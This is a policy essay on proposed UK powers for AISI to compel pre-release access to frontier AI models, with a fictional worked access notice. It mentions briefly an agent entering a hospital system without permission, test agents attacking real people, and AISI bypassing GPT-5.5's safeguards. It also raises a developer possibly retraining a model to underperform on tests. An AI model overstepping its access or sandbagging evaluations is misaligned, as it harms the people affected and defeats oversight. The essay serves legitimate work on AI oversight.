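Ofcom usually sends companies a draft of an information notice and invites comments, which helps the regulator as well as the company. If AISI did the same, a developer's engineers might explain that the logs it wants are in a different system, or that the version it has named cannot run without another tool. Learning this from a draft would delay AISI by a few days, which could be much less than the delay if the problem emerged on the first morning of a test.

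Sending a draft notice gives the developer time to delete records or retrain the model to perform badly. Requiring the developer to preserve the named records and model version from when it receives the draft would remove most of that risk. A developer that broke this duty would face a penalty for destroying evidence, as well as any penalty for what the evidence showed.

Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a minister must consult a company before giving it a national security order under clause 43, as far as that is practicable and compatible with national security. According to UK Parliament's explanatory notes, the minister may have to consider the cost of complying, the wider economic effect, and any conflict with the company's other regulatory duties. The company will usually know more about these than the minister, so skipping the consultation makes the order easier to challenge.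 The notes mention no similar duty to consult before an information notice under clause 46.

Lord Clement-Jones's proposed powers for AISI would include suspending a frontier model's use. His amendment would require ministers to make regulations about "notice, representations, appeal and enforcement", but it sets no minimum requirements for any of them. Parliament would approve the powers without knowing whether a developer would see a draft or how long it would have to reply. The government's AI agent clause also leaves its procedure to regulations.

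### Inspections and penalties under the bill

Those regulations might copy the bill's national security provisions. Under clause 47, an inspector can enter business premises at any reasonable time without a warrant. The inspector must first warn the company what could happen if it does not cooperate, and must show identification and explain the purpose if someone on the premises asks. A minister can also make the company appoint an approved inspector, and Spencer pointed out that the company might have to pay for one.

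If a company seems to have broken a requirement, the minister or regulator sends it a notification of contravention, which states the suspected breach and any proposed penalty. The company can respond before it receives a final decision, which includes reasons. The maximum penalty for ignoring an information notice or obstructing an inspection is £10 million. The maximum for disobeying a national security order is £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher.

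In the committee debate recorded on TheyWorkForYou, Narayan said that the minister alone would judge whether a company had failed to comply with an order and whether to penalise it. The minister would also have given the order. Smith raised a related concern about the AI agent clause, under which she expected politicians to impose the sanctions. An independent appeal matters more when politicians, rather than a court, set the penalty.

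The penalties may also be too slow and too small to make a frontier developer comply before a release. A company that keeps ignoring an information notice can be fined up to £50,000 a day, but only after the final decision. Even over the full eight weeks before a release, that would total £2.8 million, which is little compared with what frontier developers spend on training. A court order would be more effective, because a developer that ignored one would be in contempt. The bill lets the authorities enforce a final decision through civil proceedings, and an AI access power should let them ask for a court order as soon as a developer refuses.

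### Whether the duty to comply waits

If the data protection regulator declares that it needs information urgently, an appeal no longer suspends the duty to answer, but the company can ask a court to cancel the declaration or allow more time. The court can decide that request quickly because it concerns only the urgency of the notice.

Judicial review does not automatically suspend a notice, so the developer has to ask the judge for a temporary order. The judge compares the harm of waiting with the harm of going ahead. If the notice required a copy of the model's weights, the developer would have a strong argument for an order, since nobody could undo a leak. The argument would be weaker if AISI wanted to query the model on the developer's own servers.

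The Investigatory Powers Act takes another approach to notices that require communications companies to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. A company can ask the minister to review such a notice, and need not comply with the disputed part during the review. Amendments in 2024 barred companies from making changes in that period that would reduce the help they can already give.

For an AI model, the equivalent would be a duty to keep the tested version and its logs until the appeal ends. The duty should not stop the developer from releasing the model. Otherwise any notice would delay a release until the appeal ended, which would make Jonathan Reynolds's fear of losing access to new models much more realistic.

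### Merits appeals and judicial review

In a merits appeal, a tribunal can decide the facts again and replace the official's decision with its own. In 2019 the data protection regulator fined a London pharmacy, Doorstep Dispensaree, £275,000 for leaving patients' records in unlocked containers. The regulator thought there were about 500,000 documents, but there were fewer than 75,000. In 2021 the tribunal upheld the finding against the pharmacy and cut the fine to £92,000.

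A court on judicial review asks whether the official acted lawfully. It can correct a misreading of the Act, an unfair procedure, a disproportionate interference with a Convention right, or a factual mistake that nobody can reasonably dispute. It normally leaves disagreements between experts, such as whether a test needs ten days or fifteen, for the official to decide. If the developer wins, the court usually cancels the decision and sends it back to the official.

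The existing Network and Information Systems Regulations let companies "appeal" to a tribunal against an enforcement notice or penalty, but the term can mislead because the tribunal must apply the principles of judicial review. The Regulations provide no appeal against an information notice.

| What the company is challenging | Who hears the challenge | What they can do | Does compliance wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
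| Data protection information notice | Tribunal | Decide facts again and replace the notice | Yes, unless urgent |
| Tax notice approved by a tribunal | High Court, on judicial review | Cancel it if unlawful | Only if a judge orders it |
| Enforcement notice under the existing cyber regulations | Tribunal, on judicial review principles | Cancel all or part | Only if the tribunal orders it |
| Penalty under the bill's national security provisions | High Court, on judicial review | Cancel it if unlawful | Only if a judge orders it |

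The last row could cause difficulty under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a regulator's €6 million competition fine because Italian courts could examine the evidence and decide whether the fine was appropriate. According to the UK Parliament's notes, the government considers the bill compatible with Article 6. The High Court could probably ensure compatibility by examining a disputed penalty more closely than usual, but developers and officials would not know how closely until somebody brought a case.

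A merits appeal may suit testers better than judicial review, even if developers win more often, because the tribunal can cut part of a notice and let the rest proceed. If a court on judicial review cancels the whole notice a week before a release, AISI may have no time to serve another.

Merits appeals can be very slow when each side calls experts and appeals again. In May 2022 the data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million. The Upper Tribunal ruled only in October 2025 that UK law covered the company's conduct, and it sent the remaining issues back to the lower tribunal. A merits appeal against an access notice would therefore need strict time limits, and any further appeal should cover only points of law and not suspend the notice.

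### Attempts to shut out the courts

*R (Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019) suggests that a ban on courts questioning access notices, which a government might propose to avoid delay, would fail. The High Court had to establish that it could hear the case before it could rule on GCHQ's broad hacking warrants, because an Act provided that the tribunal's decisions, including those about its own jurisdiction, could not "be questioned in any court".

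The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the High Court could still correct the tribunal's legal mistakes. The majority thought Parliament would need much clearer words to let a tribunal decide what the law means without correction by a higher court. Lord Sumption dissented, partly because the tribunal was itself an independent judicial body that reviewed what the agencies did. His argument would not help a minister who wanted to protect an official's notice from court review, because no judge would have examined the notice.

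A restriction narrower than a complete bar can work. In 2022 Parliament barred most challenges to certain Upper Tribunal decisions refusing permission to appeal, with exceptions for serious procedural unfairness and some other faults. The Court of Appeal applied that restriction in 2023. An AI access power could similarly limit a developer to one appeal and one further challenge on a point of law. A complete bar, though meant to speed up testing, would probably delay it by causing a long dispute about the bar itself.

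### Secret notices

A company under a secrecy order may be unable to tell its customers, its investors or its own government about a notice. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. The UK government would neither confirm nor deny the order. Apple challenged the Home Secretary in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Office asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case and the names of the parties private.

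The tribunal refused in April 2025. It did not accept that publishing these "bare details" would damage national security or the public interest, and it took no position on whether the newspaper reports were accurate. It later planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026, to be held mostly in public. The parties would argue from assumed facts, so the government would not have to confirm that the notice existed.

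In August 2025, before the case was heard, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, newspapers reported a new notice limited to British users. The hearing planned for 2026 would have come about a year after the first notice. On that timetable, a developer challenging an access notice might have replaced the model before the hearing.

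Members of the US Congress also complained that British secrecy rules prevented Apple from telling them whether it had received a notice. An American AI developer would face the same restriction, and after the White House's intervention in September, the US government would probably want to know about any notice. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a company could be fined up to £10 million for breaking a secrecy order, and would generally be responsible for its employees' disclosures unless it had taken all reasonable steps to prevent them.

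Supplier directions, the government's proposed orders to stop using a risky supplier, would allow a great deal of secrecy. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) compared the proposal with the telecoms law that Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. The telecoms law requires ministers to publicly designate a supplier as a security risk and send it a copy of the order, but the new proposal did not require either step.

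Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, summarising the order and giving reasons for it, but could leave out commercially or security-sensitive details. They could order anyone they consulted beforehand to keep quiet, or decide on security grounds not to consult the supplier. If the product were an AI model, its developer might lose a customer without learning why, and would struggle to challenge an order it didn't know about. Martin reports that security officials have pushed for more openness in contentious cases, including Apple's.

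AISI would sometimes have a good reason for secrecy, such as an unfixed flaw in power station software. That would justify hiding the flaw, and perhaps the purpose of the test, but rarely the fact that AISI had served a notice. A developer may also want secrecy if the notice would reveal an unannounced model. Any secrecy order should have an end date and allow the developer to speak to its lawyers, the court and whoever oversees AISI's use of the power.

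If the government relies on secret evidence in court, a judge can hear it without the developer present. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the developer's interests but normally cannot discuss the secret material with the developer after seeing it. This works poorly for technical evidence, because the engineers who built a model are best able to spot a mistake about it.

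### Oversight by Parliament

Spencer wanted prompt parliamentary oversight because the bill's notices and inspections could impose significant costs and work on companies. Narayan gave general assurances about scrutiny but did not accept the proposal, and the committee approved the clauses without a vote.

The bill already gives Parliament some information. Ministers must lay national security orders before Parliament, unless they think this would harm national security, and must review the orders "from time to time". For supplier directions, they would instead publish notices and report each year how many directions they had given, changed and cancelled, and in which sectors. An annual total might show a sharp increase in the use of the power, but not whether a particular order was justified.

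The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material, is the existing body closest to what Spencer described, but it normally cannot examine ongoing operations. A committee overseeing access notices would need a different rule, and staff who understood AI testing. It could ask, for example, why AISI had served four notices on one developer and none on another, but a developer would still need a court to cancel a notice or award compensation.

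### Fitting a challenge into a few weeks

Enforcing an unlawful notice and delaying a lawful one can both do serious harm when a release is close. A developer that complies with an unlawful notice cannot make testers forget what they read, and English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful official decision. If an unfounded appeal delays AISI by two weeks, AISI may miss its only chance to warn hospitals before criminals can use the model. Strict time limits would reduce both risks.

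| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | AISI sends a draft with reasons, and the duty to preserve begins |
| 4 | The developer's comments are due |
| 5 | AISI serves the final notice, with a judge's approval if required |
| 7 | The time for appealing ends |
| 12 | The tribunal rules |
| 13 | Testing begins on anything that was in dispute |

A ten-day test would then end on day 22, more than four weeks after the draft. AISI could start sooner on anything the developer did not dispute. The schedule works only if AISI knows the release date early enough, so developers might have to give AISI confidential notice of major releases.

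Courts can move this quickly. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled the prime minister's suspension of Parliament unlawful 27 days after he advised the Queen to order it, and lower courts had heard the dispute first. Judges cleared their diaries for that case because it was exceptional. A tribunal for access notices would need judges on call with the right security clearance and technical advisers. Rushed hearings would also produce some mistakes, particularly about complicated technical evidence.

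The developer could also comply under seal while the tribunal considers the appeal. It would give disputed documents to an independent custodian, who would keep them from testers until the tribunal ruled. Many tests of a model run automatically, so the developer's servers could run AISI's questions and encrypt the answers before anyone saw them. AISI would have the results the day it won, and the custodian would delete them if it lost. Testers could not follow up a surprising answer during the test, and the developer would still have paid to run the test.

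Sealed answers cannot help a hospital whose network is already down. For that, AISI would need an emergency power, with a judge's review soon afterwards:

> AISI may serve an emergency notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that waiting for an ordinary notice would expose people or essential services to serious harm. The developer must comply immediately, and AISI must send the notice and its reasons to a judge on the same day. The notice ends after three working days unless the judge confirms it after giving the developer a chance to respond. Until the judge confirms the notice or it ends, AISI may use what it obtains only to prevent or reduce the harm. If the judge does not confirm the notice, AISI must delete what it obtained, except anything the judge allows it to keep to protect people from the harm.

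The bill's own emergency procedure is weaker. In urgent cases, ministers could make regulations extending their national security powers to new kinds of company before Parliament had approved them. The regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses agreed, but breaks of more than four days in either House would not count towards the 28 days. Regulations made just before the summer recess could therefore last well into the autumn without a vote. If they lapsed, anything ministers had already done under them would remain valid.

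Under the emergency notice, by contrast, AISI would have three days to justify the notice while its testers were still working out what had gone wrong. A judge might refuse to confirm it for lack of evidence that another day's testing would have produced. Letting the judge extend the notice once, for two days, would reduce that risk without letting the notice continue indefinitely.

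## A worked example: one notice, item by item

The notice below is fictional, as are the developer, the model and the incident. AISI could not serve it, because the Act it relies on is also invented.

Suppose Parliament has passed a Frontier AI Access Act. The Act lets AISI demand information, documents and use of a model, including a modified copy, if that is necessary and proportionate for assessing whether the model could attack the networks of essential services. It binds foreign developers that sell to British customers. It preserves legal professional privilege. People must answer incriminating questions, but prosecutors may not use the answers against them. AISI must give reasons for a notice, and a judge must approve any demand for weights or users' conversations. The developer has 14 days to make representations before testing starts, though AISI can cut this to five days, or start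 testing under seal, if it explains why. A tribunal hears appeals and can rewrite a notice.

Larkfield, a Californian developer with a London office, plans to release Model N on Wednesday 7 July 2027. In January, an agent running on its previous model got into a British hospital's booking system without permission. The hospital threatened to sue, and Larkfield's outside lawyers then hired a red team to investigate. On Monday 7 June, 30 days before the release, AISI serves this notice on the company:

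> To assess the safety of Model N, you must provide:
>
> 1. access to query Model N with all safeguards off;
> 2. access to fine-tune Model N;
> 3. a copy of Model N's weights;
> 4. all internal evaluation results and related communications;
> 5. the red-team report that your lawyers commissioned after the January incident;
> 6. a written account of that incident, including why you failed to prevent it;
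> 7. interviews with the two engineers responsible;
> 8. 10 million user conversations;
> 9. your contract with your cloud supplier;
>
> and any further access that AISI may require.

### Using the model: items 1 to 3

Larkfield would object to unfiltered queries because agents in AISI's July 2026 test attacked real people. AISI could reasonably reply that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The tribunal would probably let item 1 stand in full, on condition that AISI used the same controls for Model N.

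AISI has asked for too little here. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers need both the version the developer will release and one trained without refusals. With the safeguards off, AISI could measure Model N's hacking ability but not whether the safeguards would stop a criminal from using it. In tests of GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to find a way past the safeguards, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. A notice should therefore also cover the release version and allow a retest if that version changes.

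Fine-tuning access goes beyond what several developers were volunteering in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the deepest access that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai each reported giving an outside tester, and none of them reported fine-tuning. Larkfield could cite this, but industry practice does not determine what is proportionate. Its better argument is that a fine-tuned copy could be more dangerous than Model N itself.

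The tribunal could address that concern by having Larkfield run the training on its own servers and delete the copy afterwards. But Larkfield could then save AISI's examples and train its next model on them. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor keep what testers type, and the tribunal could set a similar condition for Larkfield. Testers would probably get a few rounds of fine-tuning instead of open-ended access.

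AISI would not get the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company encrypts saved versions of the model and isolates them more strictly, even during development. If Larkfield did the same, it would ask why AISI should hold a file that most Larkfield staff cannot open. AISI would need to name a test that it could not run on Larkfield's servers, and nothing in this example suggests one. The tribunal could instead order Larkfield to preserve the tested version and give AISI that version's digital fingerprint.

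### Test results and the lawyers' report: items 4 and 5

Larkfield might offer a written assurance that its internal results do not contradict AISI's findings, instead of handing over the results themselves. OpenAI gave such an assurance to the evaluation group METR, according to Charnock and colleagues. AISI should still ask for full transcripts, which can show whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the developer tested it badly. Commercial sensitivity would limit only what AISI could do with the results.

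Item 4 is still too broad. Tests of Model N's knowledge of biological viruses have nothing to do with attacks on networks, and "related communications" could include any message that mentioned a score. Testers would probably receive little beyond the full results and transcripts of the hacking tests, with confidentiality limits.

The lawyers' report is the item AISI is most likely to be denied entirely. The hospital had already threatened to sue when the lawyers hired the red team, so Larkfield has a good claim to litigation privilege if it wanted the report mainly for its defence. AISI should check whether company policy required the exercise anyway, or whether the engineers needed the report to decide if Model N was ready.

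If the claim succeeds, AISI loses the opinion of specialists who may have spent weeks on the incident. It could recover some of what they learned by running Model N in a copy of the hospital's system. AISI forgot to ask for the agent's logs from January, which would help more and which Larkfield could not withhold as privileged.

### The January incident: items 6 and 7

Larkfield has to write the account in item 6, even if it incriminates the company. Its lawyers would write it very carefully, because a regulator could still rely on it when imposing a civil penalty and the hospital might ask a court to order its disclosure. The phrase "why you failed to prevent it" would make them even more cautious, because Larkfield could not answer it directly without admitting a failure. The account testers receive would be nominally complete but probably rather uninformative.

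AISI addressed the notice to Larkfield, so it does not require either engineer to attend an interview. If AISI served the engineer who works in London with her own notice, she would have to answer and would have the same protection against prosecution. The other engineer works in San Francisco, where AISI has no practical way to compel him. He could volunteer to speak by video, but his lawyer might advise against it because the Act would not protect his answers.

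Calling them "the two engineers responsible" also suggests that AISI already blames them, which is a bad start to a compelled interview. "The two engineers on duty" would be neutral.

### Other people's information: items 8 and 9

Model N has no customers yet, so the 10 million conversations would all be with earlier models. They might show what criminals try to do with Larkfield's products, but would be weak evidence of what Model N can do. The number is also hard to justify. OpenAI used about 54,000 of its own coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra's behaviour with its predecessor's, and AISI is asking for roughly 185 times as many records. Reading them all at 50 conversations an hour would take AISI's staff 200,000 hours, so AISI would have to search them by computer. Larkfield could run that search on its own servers.

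Larkfield might offer a ready-made test set instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built to represent difficult conversations from real use. Such a set would give AISI realistic material without handing over millions of people's messages, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. AISI would need a random sample to estimate how often errors occur in ordinary use. It would probably end up with the hospital's sessions, the results of a search, and a few thousand other conversations with names removed.

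The cloud contract contains the supplier's prices and perhaps the terms of its security arrangements. Larkfield's best objection is relevance rather than secrecy, because AISI can test a model without knowing what Larkfield pays for computing. But AISI might reasonably need to know who can shut Model N down if an agent gets out of control. Larkfield could answer that in a paragraph, or provide the relevant clauses and black out the rest.

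| Item | Developer's main objection | What testers receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries with safeguards off | AISI's last test harmed outsiders | In full, with controls on the test |
| 2. Fine-tuning | The altered copy could be dangerous | Narrowed to a few rounds on Larkfield's servers |
| 3. Weights | A leak would be permanent | Nothing, but Larkfield preserves the version tested |
| 4. Internal results | Too broad, and commercially sensitive | Narrowed to hacking tests, with limits on disclosure |
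| 5. Lawyers' red-team report | Litigation privilege | Probably nothing |
| 6. Account of the incident | Self-incrimination | In full, with limits on use |
| 7. Two interviews | Wrong recipient, and one engineer is abroad | Nothing until AISI serves the London engineer, then one interview with limits on use |
| 8. 10 million conversations | Users' privacy, and Model N has no users | Narrowed to relevant sessions, search results and a sample |
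| 9. Cloud contract | Irrelevant, and the supplier's secret | Narrowed to the clauses on shutdown |

### Reviewing 40,000 documents

Suppose that item 4, as AISI wrote it, covers 40,000 documents, and a search shows that 6% of them mention a lawyer. Somebody then has to check those 2,400 documents for privilege. At 50 documents an hour, that would take one reviewer 48 hours, or six eight-hour days. Three reviewers would need two days.

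Fifty documents an hour is a fair assumption, though reviewers often fall short of it. Cole, writing for the law firm Foley, describes a project in which the team hoped for the industry standard of 50 to 60 and managed fewer than 30. In a company blog, Colaizzo (2019) quotes a client complaining that review firms "all say 60, but they really only do 50." JD Supra's *Document Review* cites RAND research finding that even expert lawyers review at most about 100. The 2,400 documents would take 80 hours at 30 an hour and 24 hours at 100.

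DISCO's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthrough*, a case study by a company that sells this service, reports an average of 50 documents an hour when reviewers also had to mark them for privilege and confidentiality. A developer's files could take longer, because a reviewer may need to ask an engineer what a release memo means. Checking a sample of 500 from the 37,600 documents that don't mention a lawyer would add ten hours of review.

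None of this would cost Larkfield much. ComplexDiscovery's *The Human Core of eDiscovery* puts most American contract lawyers at $30 to $50 an hour, so the 48 hours would cost at most $2,400 at those rates. Privilege review tends to be more expensive, but even at ten times the price, Larkfield could not reasonably say that the cost made the demand disproportionate. The review need not delay testing either, because the lawyers can read documents while AISI queries the model.

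### Making room for the tests

If Larkfield takes its full 14 days for representations, 16 of the 30 days remain, 12 of them working days. If AISI keeps the last five working days to check its results and warn operators, seven are left for testing.

That is short, but not unusual. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by miclchen that was compiled with AI and spot-checked, gives AISI's testing time as eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave anyone before releasing GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five for Grok 4.

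Seven working days would be enough for automated tests and part of a standard test, going by the AI Security Institute's early account of its work. The Institute allowed a few days for automated tests, one to two weeks for standard tests with some expert work, and several weeks for the most thorough ones. It also prepared its tests and drafted its reports before it received a model. But Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

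Cutting the time for representations to five days leaves 25 days for testing, 17 of them working days. After the same five-day reserve, AISI would have 12 working days, enough for the automated tests and most or all of a standard one. But Larkfield's lawyers would have one working week to object to nine demands, and they might miss something.

Testing under seal makes all 30 days available, or 22 working days, which is more than the 20 that the EU's code of practice recommends. But while the answers are sealed, AISI can run only the tests it has already written, because nobody can read an answer and think of a better question. If the automated tests take four days, sealing saves only about four days, however long the sealed period lasts. AISI would do best to combine the two changes by running the automated tests under seal during a five-day period for representations, then using the remaining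 17 working days for expert testing.

An outside interruption could still use up the testing time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put September's loss of access at 17 days, one day longer than the whole testing period under the original notice. AISI could reduce that risk by starting earlier, on a preliminary version of the model. OpenAI says it gave AISI continuing access to its safeguards against biological misuse, not tied to a single launch. A preliminary version may differ from the final one, so AISI would still need a few days in June to repeat the important tests.

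Larkfield has its own reason to want early results. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI's findings have led Anthropic to change its defences before a release. If AISI found a serious weakness on 6 July, Larkfield would have to choose between postponing the launch and releasing a model with a known flaw.

### Defects in the original notice

The tribunal could remove the weights and most of the contract from the notice and leave the other items. AISI's more serious mistakes affect the whole notice. The Act allows notices for assessing attacks on essential services, but AISI gave its purpose as assessing "the safety of Model N", which could include anything from hacking to bad medical advice. AISI also gave no reasons, although the Act requires them. The tribunal would have no proper purpose or reasons to compare the nine items with, so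 it would probably quash the notice.

The open-ended demand for "any further access that AISI may require" would fail even in an otherwise good notice. AISI also did not get a judge's approval for items 3 and 8. That mistake might invalidate only those two items, but it would make the tribunal less likely to trust AISI's judgement on the others.

If the tribunal quashed the notice on 20 June and AISI served a corrected one the next day, another 14 days for representations would end on 4 July. AISI would then have only two days to test Model N.

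### The redraft

Before serving the new version, AISI gets a judge's approval for paragraph 7.

> 1. AISI needs to know whether Model N could break into the networks of essential services, and whether its safeguards would prevent this, so that AISI can warn operators before you release the model on 7 July. AISI is concerned because an agent running on your previous model entered a hospital's booking system in January, and your published tests do not cover that kind of attack.
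> 2. From 14 June to 6 July, you must let up to eight AISI testers query Model N on your servers, both as you intend to release it and in a version without filters or refusal training. You must give them at least as much computing power as you used for your own hacking tests. AISI will restrict the model's internet access and monitor every test live.
> 3. If you change Model N or its safeguards during that period, you must tell AISI the same day and let it repeat any test.
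> 4. You must run up to three rounds of fine-tuning on examples that AISI supplies and let AISI test the resulting models. You must not keep a copy of the examples, and you must delete the altered models by 7 July.
> 5. By 16 June, you must provide the results and transcripts of your hacking tests of Model N, and the agent's logs from the January incident.
> 6. By 16 June, you must state which systems the agent entered, when your staff noticed, what they did next and what you have changed since.
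> 7. By 21 June, you must search UK customers' conversations since 1 January for attempts to enter a computer system without permission. After removing names and screening for legal advice, you must give AISI the matches and a random sample of 3,000 others.
> 8. You must preserve the tested version of Model N for a year and give AISI its digital fingerprint by 11 June.
> 9. You may withhold legally privileged material, but you must list what you withhold and why.
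> 10. You have until 11 June to make representations. AISI has shortened the usual 14 days because of your release date. Until 11 June, your servers must run AISI's automated tests and encrypt the answers. Nobody may read the answers until AISI has considered your representations.
> 11. The attached sheet explains the penalties and how to appeal.

AISI has dropped the weights, the contract and the lawyers' report, which it was unlikely to get. It can ask separately who is able to shut the model down. In return, it gets the agent's logs, the release version of the model and about five more working days with readable answers. Without the demand for "related communications", Larkfield has far fewer than 40,000 documents to review.

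The computing power requirement in paragraph 2 addresses a problem AISI raised in July 2026. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests can underestimate a model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Without a minimum, Larkfield could comply with the notice but allow so few queries that Model N looked harmless. Larkfield's own testing budget is a convenient minimum because the company cannot easily call that amount unreasonable, though a developer that did little testing would have to provide AISI with little computing power.

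AISI would serve the London engineer with a separate notice. AISI should read the January logs first, because it may find answers to half its questions there and will see which of the rest only she can answer.

Larkfield would probably still object to paragraph 7. Searching every UK customer's conversations is a large intrusion for a test of a model that none of them has used. AISI's best argument is that the search could reveal other incidents like the one in January. The tribunal could suspend that paragraph while it decided, and AISI could carry on testing Model N.
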